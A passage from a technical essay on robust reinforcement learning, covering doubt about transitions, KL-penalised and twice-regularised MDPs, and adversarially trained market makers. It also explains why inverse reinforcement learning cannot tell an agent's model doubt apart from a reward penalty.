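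If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same two changes would raise the average score by only about 0.05 and 0.007 points. It therefore matters whether a particular reward model has heavy-tailed errors, but ordinary sampling may not reveal whether it does. A developer who checked a million responses from the original model would expect to find about one overrated by more than 1,000 points, and would almost certainly find none overrated by more than a million.

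## Doubt about transitions in reinforcement learning

An error in a reward reduces the agent's return by the size of the error each time the agent collects that reward. If a transition probability is wrong instead, the agent is harmed only by being sent to a different state, so the loss depends on how much worse that state is.

Suppose a rover has to cross rocky ground. On the short route, it reaches a goal worth 10 points with probability 0.9, and hits a rock and gets nothing with probability 0.1. The long route is safe and worth 8 points after deductions for its length. A rover that trusts these numbers takes the short route, which is worth 9 points on average. If the true chance of hitting a rock is 0.4, the short route is worth only 6, so the rover overestimates its value by 3 points. If the goal were worth 1 point, the same error in the probability would make the estimate only 0.3 points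 too high.

In general, if the reference model has next-state probabilities $P$ and the true ones are $\hat P$, the error changes the value of an action by

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\left[\hat P(s'|s,a) - P(s'|s,a)\right]V(s').$$

If every next state has the same value, the sum is zero no matter how wrong the model is. Turning doubt about transitions into a penalty therefore requires knowing $V$, and a penalty that depends on $V$ may not transfer to another problem.

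### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning problem, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer replaces the single set of probabilities with a collection of candidates, called an uncertainty set, and looks for the policy with the best return under the worst candidate. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) laid the foundations for this approach.

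With an arbitrary uncertainty set, this problem can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Most methods therefore assume rectangularity, which means that the opponent chooses the transition probabilities in each state without limiting its choices in other states. A robust Bellman equation can then deal with one state at a time.

This assumption gives the opponent too much freedom when errors have a common cause. A rover with a bent wheel pulls to the left everywhere, but a rectangular set lets it pull left beside one rock and right beside the next. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the assumption that allows for some common causes. Its transition probabilities are mixtures of a few basic distributions, and the opponent distorts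 these. A single distortion then affects every state and action that draws on the same distribution.

The opponent may make one choice per state for all actions together (s-rectangularity) or a separate choice for each action ((s,a)-rectangularity). Suppose two tunnels lead to a goal worth 10, and the opponent can block them with probabilities that add up to at most 1. In the worst case, a rover that always takes the left tunnel earns nothing, while one that picks a tunnel at random earns 5. If the opponent can instead block each tunnel with probability up to one half, whatever it does to the other, every policy earns 5 in the worst case and the rover has no reason to randomise.

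### Charging the opponent for each transition

Instead of a fixed set, the designer can allow all transition probabilities and charge the opponent theta times their relative entropy at each step. Applying the exponential duality to the value of the next state gives

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\min_{\hat P}\left\{E_{\hat P}[V(s')] + \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P)\right\} = r(s,a) - \gamma\theta\log E_P\!\left[e^{-V(s')/\theta}\right].$$

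Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the update is $r - \theta\log E[e^{-V/\theta}]$. Hansen and Sargent adopted the discounted version of this recursion in 1995.

With theta at 5, the rover values the short route at $-5\log(0.9e^{-2} + 0.1) = 7.53$, which is 1.47 below its average, so it takes the long route, worth 8. If all the payoffs were halved, the deduction would be only 0.29, and the rover would take the short route, then worth 4.21, over the long one, worth 4. Subtracting a fixed 1.47 from the short route's average would therefore reproduce the rover's choice in the first problem but not in the second.

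*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares this penalised version with one that has a fixed budget, under several measures of distance. With total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, the penalised update is equivalent to capping the value of each next state at theta above that of the worst state in the whole problem. If hitting a rock is the worst state and theta is 5, the short route is worth 4.5 and the long route 5. The long route was worth 8 under relative entropy, and it is worth less here because total variation lets the opponent add a chance of ending at a rock even though the reference model gives that route none.

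With relative entropy, the penalised version is easier to solve than the fixed-budget version, which requires a numerical search at every update. The learning guarantee that He and colleagues prove for the budget version also needs an extra assumption, that no possible transition is too rare. In a small simulated problem, the two versions produced policies that performed similarly, and both did better than an ordinary policy once the test environment differed enough from the training one. On Frozen Lake, a standard test where an agent must cross ice without falling into holes, the robust policies did better in most of the altered environments.

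### The matching risk-sensitive agent

Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, prove a general equivalence that includes the relative-entropy update. Their risk-sensitive agent treats its model as correct but evaluates the next state with a convex risk measure $\sigma$. Such a measure never rises when every outcome improves, and it falls by $m$ when every outcome improves by $m$. The risk of a weighted average of two gambles is also never more than the same weighted average of their risks. The agent values each action at its reward minus $\gamma$ times the risk $\sigma$ of the next state's value.

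Every convex risk measure corresponds to a penalty on an opponent's changes to the transition probabilities. Zhang and colleagues show that the risk-sensitive agent and the robust agent with the matching penalty assign the same value to every stationary policy and share an optimal policy. As with variational preferences, a fixed uncertainty set is a special case. The relative-entropy penalty corresponds to the risk measure $\sigma = \theta\log E[e^{-V/\theta}]$.

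This agent applies the risk measure only to the next state and averages over its own random actions. A rover that flips a fair coin between the two routes therefore values this plan at 7.77, halfway between 7.53 and 8. An older definition, the Markov risk measure, agrees with this one on policies that never randomise but can give a different value to policies that do. In its robust counterpart, the opponent's options generally depend on the policy.

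### Penalising the policy and the value together

Solving the opponent's problem at every update can be slow. In 2021, Derman and colleagues avoided this step with a formula they called twice regularised because its penalty depends on both the policy and the value function. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to agents that learn from experience.

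In each state, let the errors in the rewards have length at most $\alpha_r$. Let the errors in the transition probabilities form a table $e(s',a)$ of length at most $\alpha_P$, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. A table of errors reduces the value of the policy by

$$-\gamma\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a|s)\,e(s',a)\,v(s').$$

The loss is largest when $e(s',a)$ is proportional to $-\pi(a|s)v(s')$, and it then equals $\gamma\alpha_P\|\pi_s\|\|v\|$. Adding the loss from wrong rewards gives the whole penalty:

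$$\|\pi_s\|\left(\alpha_r + \gamma\alpha_P\|v\|\right).$$

For this uncertainty set, every policy has exactly the same value in the robust problem and the penalised one. But the set includes transition tables that are not valid probability distributions, because the errors for an action need not sum to zero.

Suppose there are 100 states, all equally likely to come next and all worth 10, with $\gamma$ at 0.9 and $\alpha_P$ at 0.01. Changing the probabilities cannot hurt the agent if they still sum to 1, because every next state is equally good. But the value function has length 100, so an agent that never randomises incurs a penalty of 0.9. The opponent produces this penalty by lowering each probability from 0.01 to 0.009, so that they sum to only 0.9.

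Requiring the errors to sum to zero would replace $\|v\|$ with the length of $v$ after subtracting its mean, which is zero in this example. Derman and colleagues acknowledge that Kumar and colleagues (2022) restrict the set to true probabilities, and that this produces less cautious policies but takes more computation.

Derman and colleagues also need an upper limit on $\alpha_P$ to guarantee that the method finds the best policy. Part of this limit is a minimum over pairs of vectors, and they describe the meaning of this minimum as unclear. The minimum equals the smallest transition probability in the reference model, so the condition prevents any probability from becoming negative. In a maze, one move can reach only a few squares, so the smallest probability is zero and the guarantee doesn't hold for any positive $\alpha_P$. The method may still work there, since the condition is sufficient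 but not shown to be necessary.

### Running times and robustness tests

Derman and colleagues first compared planning times on a five-by-five grid with two squares that give rewards. The ordinary method does not account for model error, and the robust one solves the opponent's problem numerically at every update. The table also includes times for single learning steps in two later experiments.

| Task | Ordinary | Twice regularised | Robust |
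|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating one policy on the small grid | 0.008 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 54.8 seconds |
| Finding the best policy, one evaluation step per round | 0.01 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 118.6 seconds |
| Finding the best policy, four evaluation steps per round | 0.01 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 98.1 seconds |
| One learning step for a simulated Mars rover | 0.001 milliseconds | 0.008 milliseconds | 30 milliseconds |
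| One learning step for a neural network balancing a pole | 0.25 milliseconds | 0.83 milliseconds | 7.7 milliseconds |

On the small grid, the twice-regularised and robust methods gave the same value for the policy, as the theorem predicts. The speed-up of several thousand times is relative to a slow general-purpose approach. Faster robust algorithms exist for some uncertainty sets, and the relative-entropy update needs no numerical search.

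They then tested the trained policies in altered environments. When the rovers' moves became more random, the twice-regularised rover performed about as well as the robust one, and both were less sensitive to the change than the ordinary rover. In Mountaincar, a standard task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the twice-regularised agent coped with changes in gravity much better than the other two.

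These results are hard to attribute to the penalty. In the experiments the opponent chose separately for each action, and every action had the same radii, so the deduction was $\alpha_r + \gamma\alpha_P\|v\|$ for every action in every state. In a task that never ends, a constant deduction leaves the best policy unchanged. In a task that ends, it penalises each additional step. The Mountaincar agent already loses a point for every step before it reaches the goal, so losing slightly more per step does not change which policy is best. The improvement must therefore come from the penalty's effect on learning, or from chance, which is possible with only five training runs.

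### A bound for maximum-entropy learning

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is exactly equivalent to protection against a set of wrong rewards. For wrong dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound, and the agent has to train on a different reward from the one the designer cares about. If the designer wants a high total of a positive reward $r$ over $T$ steps, the training reward is

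$$\bar r = \frac1T\log r(s,a) + H[s'|s,a],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm gives low rewards more influence, and the entropy term favours places where the next state is already unpredictable, which are harder for an opponent to exploit.

Let $J(\pi;p,r)$ be the expected total reward plus the entropy of the actions when the dynamics are $p$. With discrete actions, the guarantee is

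$$\min_{\tilde p}\,J(\pi;\tilde p,r) \;\ge\; T\exp\!\left(J(\pi;p,\bar r) - \epsilon\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ limits how far the opponent can change the dynamics. The theorem as printed omits $\epsilon$ from the right side, and without it the inequality can fail. With one state, one step and ten equally likely actions that each pay 1, the left side is $1 + \log 10$, or 3.3, and the printed right side is 10. The smallest $\epsilon$ that allows even the original dynamics is $\log 10$, which reduces the right side to 1. Since $\epsilon$ is the same for every policy, the correction does not affect which policy has the best guarantee.

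The bound can also be loose. If two steps give rewards of 1 and 9, the total is 10, but averaging the logarithms gives a geometric mean of 3 per step, or 6 in total, before any allowance for changed dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine state that maximum-entropy learning is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on, and that it may not protect against the uncertainty sets other researchers use, such as those based on KL divergence.

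Their experiments were more encouraging than the bound. On benchmark tasks where the masses changed after training, a maximum-entropy agent with a large entropy bonus did at least as well as two algorithms designed for robustness. In another task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the most damaging shift in the hole's position. Both the maximum-entropy agent and an ordinary one almost always succeeded when the shift was small. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded, and beyond that neither did. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes to the hole, while the ordinary agent always used the same one.

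Having many routes helps when a change in the environment blocks one of them. It helps less in the rover's case, where one route is more dangerous. With an entropy bonus, the rover divides its trips more evenly but would still take the short route more than half the time.

### Learning about states that only the worst case reaches

An agent usually gathers its experience in a training environment that follows the reference model. This experience is enough when only the rewards are in doubt, because wrong rewards do not change which states a given policy visits. Derman and colleagues show that, for reward errors of limited length, an agent can learn how to improve its policy from ordinary experience. For wrong transitions, the corresponding formula in Zhang and colleagues averages over the states the agent would visit under the worst-case model, and the agent may rarely see those states in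 training.

He and colleagues measure this mismatch with the supremal visitation ratio. For each policy and state, they divide how often the agent reaches the state under the worst-case model by how often it does so under the reference model, then take the highest result. If a rover falls into a canyon once in 10,000 trips under the reference model but once in ten in the worst case, the ratio is at least 1,000. They prove that, in the hardest problems, the total shortfall during training grows at least in proportion to the square root of this ratio, and that their algorithm's shortfall depends on the ratio in the same way. They also construct problems in which the ratio grows exponentially with the number of actions.

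Strong doubt can make learning harder still, because the value then depends more on rare bad outcomes. In the relative-entropy case, Zhang and colleagues bound the amount of recorded data their algorithm needs. With a discount factor of 0.99, lowering theta from 100 to 10 multiplies the theta-dependent part of the bound by about 650,000. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether such rapid growth is unavoidable or comes from their method of proof, though results in similar settings suggest it is unavoidable.

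### Using both penalties at once

Gu and colleagues combine a policy penalty with doubt about transitions in one objective, which suggests that the penalty cannot replace the doubt. The agent incurs a penalty of $\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for departing from a reference policy, while an opponent chooses the worst transitions, either within a set or subject to a penalty for changing them. The best policy still weights each action by $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta Q}$, but $Q$ now allows for the worst transitions. Separate parameters set the policy penalty and the doubt about transitions.

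They include the policy penalty because it makes the best policy easier to compute when there are very many actions, and because it keeps the agent close to an established baseline in areas such as healthcare and driving. These reasons have little to do with wrong dynamics. They prove that the average shortfall of their algorithm shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training episodes, the same rate as for robust methods without a policy penalty.

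The rover example shows how the two penalties differ. In the table, the policy penalty has a weight of 1 and a reference policy that takes each route half the time, and theta is 5. The last two columns give the rover's average return when the model is wrong in one of two ways. In the first, the chance of hitting a rock on the short route is really 0.4, and in the second, the long route is really worth 6 instead of 8.

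| Rover | Probability of short route | Return if rocks are more likely | Return if the long route is overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or doubt | 1 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Policy penalty only | 0.73 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Doubt about transitions only | 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Both | 0.38 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The policy penalty only pulls the rover towards an even split between the two routes, so even a very strong penalty never makes it prefer the long one. Doubt about transitions can make the rover prefer the long route, but it gives the rover no reason to mix the routes unless they are exactly tied. The doubting rover loses most from the overrated route because it relied entirely on the stated value of 8.

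The designer could reproduce the 38% in the last row with a policy penalty alone, by choosing a reference policy that takes the short route 19% of the time. But to choose that policy, the designer would first have to work out which route is dangerous and how bad a crash would be.

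## What behaviour leaves open about an agent's objective

The rover's designer wrote its training objective, so she knows whether its caution came from a policy penalty, doubt about the transitions, or both. Someone who only watches the rover has to infer the cause from the routes it takes, and that inference can be wrong. For example, researchers have trained some automated market makers to avoid large inventories without penalising inventory, so an observer could mistakenly conclude that their objective included such a penalty.

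### A cautious market maker with no inventory penalty

*Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) models market making as a game between two learning programs. The market maker posts a buying and a selling price at each of 200 steps. The adversary gains whatever the market maker loses. It sees the market maker's inventory and can change the market's conditions at every step. The price has a volatility of 2 over a session, and the adversary can choose any drift from −5 to 5 per session. It can also change, by up to 25% in either direction, the arrival rate of orders and how quickly fills become less likely as quotes move away from the price.

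Other market makers trained in a fixed market with no drift, or in one whose conditions changed at random between sessions. The reward was the change in the value of the market maker's cash and shares. In some runs, Spooner and Savani subtracted a penalty proportional to squared inventory from the reward at each step. They tested every market maker on 100,000 sessions in the fixed market.

| Training | Charge | Final wealth (mean ± standard deviation) | Sharpe ratio | Standard deviation of final inventory |
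|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 0 | 67.0 ± 12.0 | 5.57 | 7.55 |
| Random markets | 0 | 66.7 ± 11.8 | 5.65 | 7.14 |
| Adversary controls drift | 0 | 65.5 ± 6.9 | 9.51 | 2.14 |
| Adversary controls arrivals | 0 | 66.9 ± 13.1 | 5.11 | 7.76 |
| Adversary controls fills | 0 | 66.9 ± 12.7 | 5.27 | 7.92 |
| Adversary controls all three | 0 | 65.1 ± 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.94 |
| Fixed market | 0.001 | 66.1 ± 7.4 | 8.94 | 2.97 |
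| Fixed market | 0.01 | 63.4 ± 6.8 | 9.36 | 1.45 |

Training against the drift adversary lowered the market maker's mean wealth by about 2% and made its final inventory much less variable. The adversary learned to push the price down as hard as it could whenever the market maker owned shares, and up whenever it owed them. This is the worst case for a drift that can move freely within a band. In theory, the market maker should therefore quote roughly as if the price had no drift and it paid 5 for every share it held or owed over a whole session, or 0.025 per step.

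The market maker's reward did not include that charge. But an observer who assumed that the market maker knew the fixed market's true conditions would conclude that its objective penalised inventory. The observer would estimate a charge between 0.001 and 0.01 times squared inventory, based on the spread of final inventories.

The adversaries that controlled only arrivals or only fills had no such effect. They made trading as difficult as possible at every inventory level, so the market maker had no particular reason to avoid a large inventory.

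Spooner and Savani's proofs cover only a one-step game. That game has an equilibrium whether the adversary controls the drift alone or all three conditions, and they note that the quotes resemble those of a short-sighted agent with a running inventory penalty. The printed formula reverses the sign of the drift, which would make a market maker guarding against a fall in price more eager to buy. For the 200-step game, they retrained each program while holding the other's strategy fixed, and neither changed its strategy. This is evidence of an approximate equilibrium, though retraining can miss a better reply.

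In *Robust Market Making* (2023), Wang, Ventre and Polukarov repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and let some market makers decline to quote, an option they rarely used. With no inventory charge, the Sharpe ratio rose from 5.93 after training in the fixed market to 16.54 after training against an adversary with all three controls. But it also rose to about 13.4 when the adversary controlled only arrivals or only fills, and to 14.8 with random training. Guarding against drift cannot explain the gains from adversaries that had no control over the price, so something else in the training must have made profits steadier.

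Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, studied a market where orders trigger further orders and trades move the price. They kept small inventory charges in the reward, so their results cannot show whether caution appears without them. The original adversarial method produced higher average wealth in the worst tenth of sessions than random training in only 9 of 19 test markets. However, the adversary in their version keeps conditions fixed throughout a session, while Spooner and Savani's could reverse the drift as soon as the market maker's position changed sign, which gave the market maker more reason to keep positions small.

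### One policy, many pairs of reward and doubt

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any method for doing this needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about the rule that takes the agent from its reward to its policy. I will call this rule the planner. Most methods assume that the agent knows how the world works and either always chooses the best action or chooses better actions more often.

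Write $p_\theta$ for a robust planner with a given theta and $p_\infty$ for a planner that trusts the reference model. If $U$ is the reward and $D$ is the deduction that the worst case leaves behind, then

$$p_\theta(U) = p_\infty(U - D).$$

An agent with reward $U$ who doubts her model therefore has the same policy as an agent with reward $U - D$ who trusts it. An observer with a perfect record of the policy still cannot tell which agent produced it.

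Many intermediate pairs of doubt weight and penalty coefficient $\phi$ also produce the same behaviour. The market maker from the earlier example with a doubt weight of 20 and no dislike of inventory posts the same quotes as any trader for whom half the doubt weight plus $\phi$ equals 10.

| Doubt weight | Drift she fears with three shares (cents a second) | Her own dislike of holding three shares (cents a second) |
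|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 10 | −0.3 | 0.45 |
| 20 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 30 | −0.9 | −0.45 |

The trader in the last row likes holding a position, but she doubts the drift so much that she keeps her position as small as the others keep theirs. All four traders post the same quotes at every time and inventory level.

### Why one environment is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning already had an identification problem before anyone added doubt, since reward shaping changes the rewards without changing the best policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given policy when the agent's objective includes an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$. For any function $v$ of the state, there is exactly one such reward that makes $v$ the agent's value function:

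$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

The observer knows the policy $\pi$, the transition probabilities $P$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, but knows nothing about $v$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so one number per state remains free.

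Suppose an agent can move between rooms A and B. At every step it stays or switches with equal probability. The discount factor is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 1. The agent might not care which room it is in. But it would behave identically if its reward were 1 for staying in A, 10 for leaving A, 0 for staying in B and −9 for entering A. Being in A would then be worth 10 more than being in B. Leaving A gives 9 more reward than staying but loses 0.9 × 10 = 9 of future value, so the agent is indifferent between leaving and staying.

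A different discount factor separates these explanations. If $\gamma$ falls to 0.5, the agent that does not care about rooms still switches half the time, but the agent with the complicated rewards leaves A 98% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two agents that have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. If their environments differ enough, in a sense the theorem makes precise, at most one reward fits both agents' behaviour, up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the intuition that two rewards stay indistinguishable only if their difference is a shaping term in both environments.

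### A second environment when the agent has doubts

Cao and colleagues assume that the agents plan with the true transition probabilities. If an agent instead plans for a worst case, two things can happen to an observer who makes the same assumption.

The observer may find that no reward fits the behaviour, which at least shows that something is wrong with the assumptions. The engineer who doubts the drift of her antenna's pointing error corrects the error faster when there is more noise. An engineer with quadratic costs who trusts her model corrects at the same rate whatever the noise, so no single quadratic cost can explain the doubting engineer's behaviour at two noise levels. In problems with many actions, finding no fit should be the usual outcome, because two environments then give more equations than unknowns.

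A false reward that fits both environments is a worse problem. Suppose the market maker who doubts the drift also randomises her quotes slightly, as the theorem requires, and an observer watches her in a quiet market and a busy one. A penalty of 0.1 cents a second times squared inventory explains her quotes in both, because doubt about the drift leads to the same deduction whatever the arrival rate. If the two markets differ enough for the theorem to apply, the observer can prove that no other reward fits, up to a constant, and will therefore reject her actual reward. The proof is valid, but the observer has assumed the wrong model of how she plans. Doubt is therefore hardest to recognise when it is equivalent to the kind of penalty that a firm can most easily write down in advance.

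The problem is similar when the observer compares different people. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has an observer watch two experts who have the same reward but work in different environments. If one expert doubts her model and the other does not, an observer who treats both as confident will mistake the difference in doubt for evidence about their shared reward.

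### Rewards attached to outcomes

In Cao and colleagues' formula, the reward depends on the state and the action. A reward can also depend on what happens next, such as whether the rover reaches its goal or hits a rock. They treat the difference as unimportant because, in a fixed environment, such a reward can be replaced with its average. This replacement works for an agent who trusts the model, but not for a robust one.

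Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward leave behaviour the same. For the two standard models of an agent that randomises, only two kinds of change do this: shaping and what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

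The rover has a 0.1 chance of hitting a rock on its short route. A rover that trusts this figure values the route at 9 in every row of the following table, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which row is correct. The third row describes a rover that likes hitting rocks.

| Reward at the goal | Reward at a rock | Value if the rover trusts the model | Value if theta is 5 | Average reward if rocks become more likely (0.4) |
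|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 7.53 | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.00 | 9 |
| 0 | 90 | 9 | 0.53 | 36 |

The last column shows why this matters for prediction. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities for an action change, the average reward the observer infers for that action can take any value. An observer who learned the rover's reward on safe ground therefore has no guarantee about what that reward implies on dangerous ground.

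These results hold the planner fixed and vary the reward. They don't cover the two market makers whose quotes match, because those two differ in both planner and reward. With the planner fixed at trust, $U$ and $U - D$ generally lead to different policies.

If the planner is robust and the observer knows theta, shaping still doesn't change behaviour, because the shaping terms cancel along every path, whichever model generates it. But redistribution changes the robust rover's behaviour, because the opponent shifts probability towards the worse outcome. An observer who knew that theta was 5 could tell the three rows apart. An agent's doubt about its model therefore removes one of the ambiguities that remain when an agent trusts its model, but only for an observer who knows how strong the doubt is.

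### A planner that is only slightly wrong

No simple planner describes people exactly, so in practice every observer uses a somewhat wrong one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

This analysis covers the robust case, because an observer who overlooks an agent's doubt is using the wrong planner. Even a small error in the planner can mislead the observer. Ten seconds before the session ends, for example, a doubt weight of 20 moves the market maker's selling quote by at most half a cent at any inventory. An observer whose planner misjudged her quotes by half a cent could therefore mistake that error for the entire inventory penalty, or miss the penalty altogether.

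Skalse and Abate's survey of earlier work describes more encouraging experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021). Wrong planners caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the planner became more accurate. Including doubt in the planner might therefore help, even if the planner models it crudely.

### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour will not recover that person's reward. They allow the planner to be any function from rewards to policies and assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

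With no limits on the planner, every reward fits every policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of each pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They find that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner always produces the observed policy.
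- The agent earns 1 for doing exactly what it does and nothing otherwise, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent loses 1 for doing exactly what it does, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any pair that fits must generate the policy, so a program that describes the pair needs only a short addition to describe the policy too. Each absurd pair needs only a description of the policy and a few more lines of code, so no other pair that fits can be much simpler. A similar argument shows that reversing both the reward and the planner barely changes the complexity. On this measure, a market maker who dislikes inventory and quotes well is about as simple as one who loves inventory and quotes as badly as possible.

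These results depend on a programming language that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person's reward and planner is more complex than the absurd pairs. Their main support for this is the number and variety of human biases, and the failure of past attempts to find a simple account.

Both descriptions of the cautious market maker fall within this framework. We can use common sense to rule out a planner that ignores its reward or does the opposite of what the reward requires, but not to choose between a trader who distrusts her forecast and one who dislikes inventory.

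Preferring the simpler description doesn't help much in telling the two apart either. A short program can convert one into the other by solving the trader's problem, computing the deduction and then adding or subtracting it, so their lengths differ by little more than it takes to write down theta. Observing the agent in more environments can help if the reward has to stay the same in all of them, because the antenna engineer who trusts her model would need a new penalty for each noise level. But no number of environments can rule out the absurd pairs.

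Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they plan, because behaviour alone cannot establish these. An observer of a market maker might assume that she cares only about money, and would then attribute all of her caution to doubt. That assumption is plausible for many traders, but it would be wrong for a trader whose firm charges her for inventory.

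### Inferring reward and doubt together

An observer can try to infer the reward and the attitude to risk at the same time, instead of assuming a planner. Majumdar and colleagues proposed such a method in 2017 and tested it on ten people playing a simulated driving game. In 2018, Singh and colleagues analysed agents with different forms of risk sensitivity.

Majumdar and colleagues describe a driver's attitude to risk with a coherent risk measure, which scores a gamble by its worst average over a set of probability distributions. Gilboa and Schmeidler's ambiguity-averse agent uses the same formula. A driver who is risk-averse on this measure might therefore believe the stated odds and dislike the gamble, or might distrust the odds.

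Inferring both quantities together does not remove the trade-off between them. Suppose an observer initially considers every doubt weight from 0 to 20 equally likely and is similarly uncertain about the inventory penalty. If the observer then learned the market maker's quotes perfectly, they would know that half the doubt weight plus the penalty coefficient is 10, but they would still consider every doubt weight from 0 to 20 equally likely.

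A method can give a definite answer only if something rules out most of these combinations. Often this is the list of features that the reward may depend on, which the analyst chooses. If the list for a market maker includes cash but not squared inventory, the method has to attribute her caution to doubt about her model, whereas adding squared inventory lets it attribute her caution to the reward alone. Choices between bets with known and unknown odds, as in Strzalecki's method, give better information because doubt affects only the bets with unknown odds.

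Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the planner and the reward in two separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties. Learning how someone plans also requires examples in which the observer already knows what that person wants, and a record of a trader's quotes does not include that information.

### When an equivalent description is good enough

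Predicting or copying an agent's behaviour doesn't require knowing which description is true, as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate accept that imitation does not require the agent's true preferences, and Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every remaining candidate leads to the same result. A firm that wants software to copy its market maker in the same market can give the software the inventory penalty and ignore her doubts about the model.

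Cao and colleagues explain why this is often not enough by citing the economist Robert Lucas. He argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to past behaviour may fail to predict the effect of a new policy. For example, an observer who watches the two antenna engineers while the pointing error has a variance of 1 per second sees the same behaviour from both. The table gives the speed of correction as a multiple of the error.

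| Variance of the noise per second | Doubts her model (theta 4), cost $x^2 + c^2$ | Trusts her model, cost $2x^2 + c^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| 1 (observed) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

No amount of further data at the original noise level would improve the prediction for another level.

The equivalent description can still hold after a change. For example, the market maker's penalty still predicts her quotes if orders start to arrive twice as often. If the volatility doubles instead, her deduction at three shares rises from 0.9 to 3.6 cents a second, while an observer who inferred a fixed charge still expects 0.9. The observer could correctly guess that the charge grows with the variance of the price, but the original record doesn't support the guess, because a trader with a real fixed charge of 0.9 cents would have left the same record.

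The distinction also matters to anyone acting on the agent's behalf. Suppose the reference model is correct and the doubting engineer hands her job to a program that knows this. Given her actual costs, the program would correct at a speed of 1.00 times the error. Given the costs inferred from her behaviour, it would correct at 1.41 times the error, and her average cost would be about 6% higher than necessary. The opposite mistake, treating a real dislike of error as doubt, would also raise the average cost by 6%.

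The loss is larger when she doubts her model more. With a theta of 2.1, she corrects at 4.58 times the error, and an observer who assumes she trusts her model would infer a cost of $21x^2 + c^2$. A program that used this cost would make her average cost 2.4 times what it needed to be. The program would reproduce her behaviour exactly, including the caution she would want it to drop if she knew her model was right.

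### Looking inside the agent

An observer could try to settle the question for a trained program by examining its internal workings, but no published study appears to have looked inside a neural network for a worst-case belief or an inventory penalty of this kind. The three studies of adversarially trained market makers report only trading results, such as profits, spreads or final inventories.

Spooner and Savani's market maker would be a poor first case for looking inside an agent to find its objective. It computes its quotes from polynomials in time and inventory, so its policy is a few lists of coefficients. These coefficients determine how the quotes respond to inventory, which an observer can already see from the quotes. The program has no separate component that could store a price forecast.

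The value function their program learns during training would not settle the question either, because the equivalence between a drift band and an inventory charge covers values as well as policies. In theory, a market maker trained against the drift adversary should learn the same value function as one trained without drift but with the matching charge.

Yang and Xu's best-performing market maker uses a small recurrent network to summarise its last 40 observations. They suggest that this memory helps it recognise when a burst of orders is building up, but they base this on its better performance and do not examine what the network stores. The market maker observes only the time and its own inventory, so it has no direct information about price drift.

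A program that predicts prices and rewards separately before choosing an action would be easier to interpret. If its caution came from a worst-case belief, its price forecasts should become more pessimistic as its position grows. If the caution came from a penalty, the forecasts should stay accurate and the predicted rewards should fall.

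## Tests that separate doubt from preference

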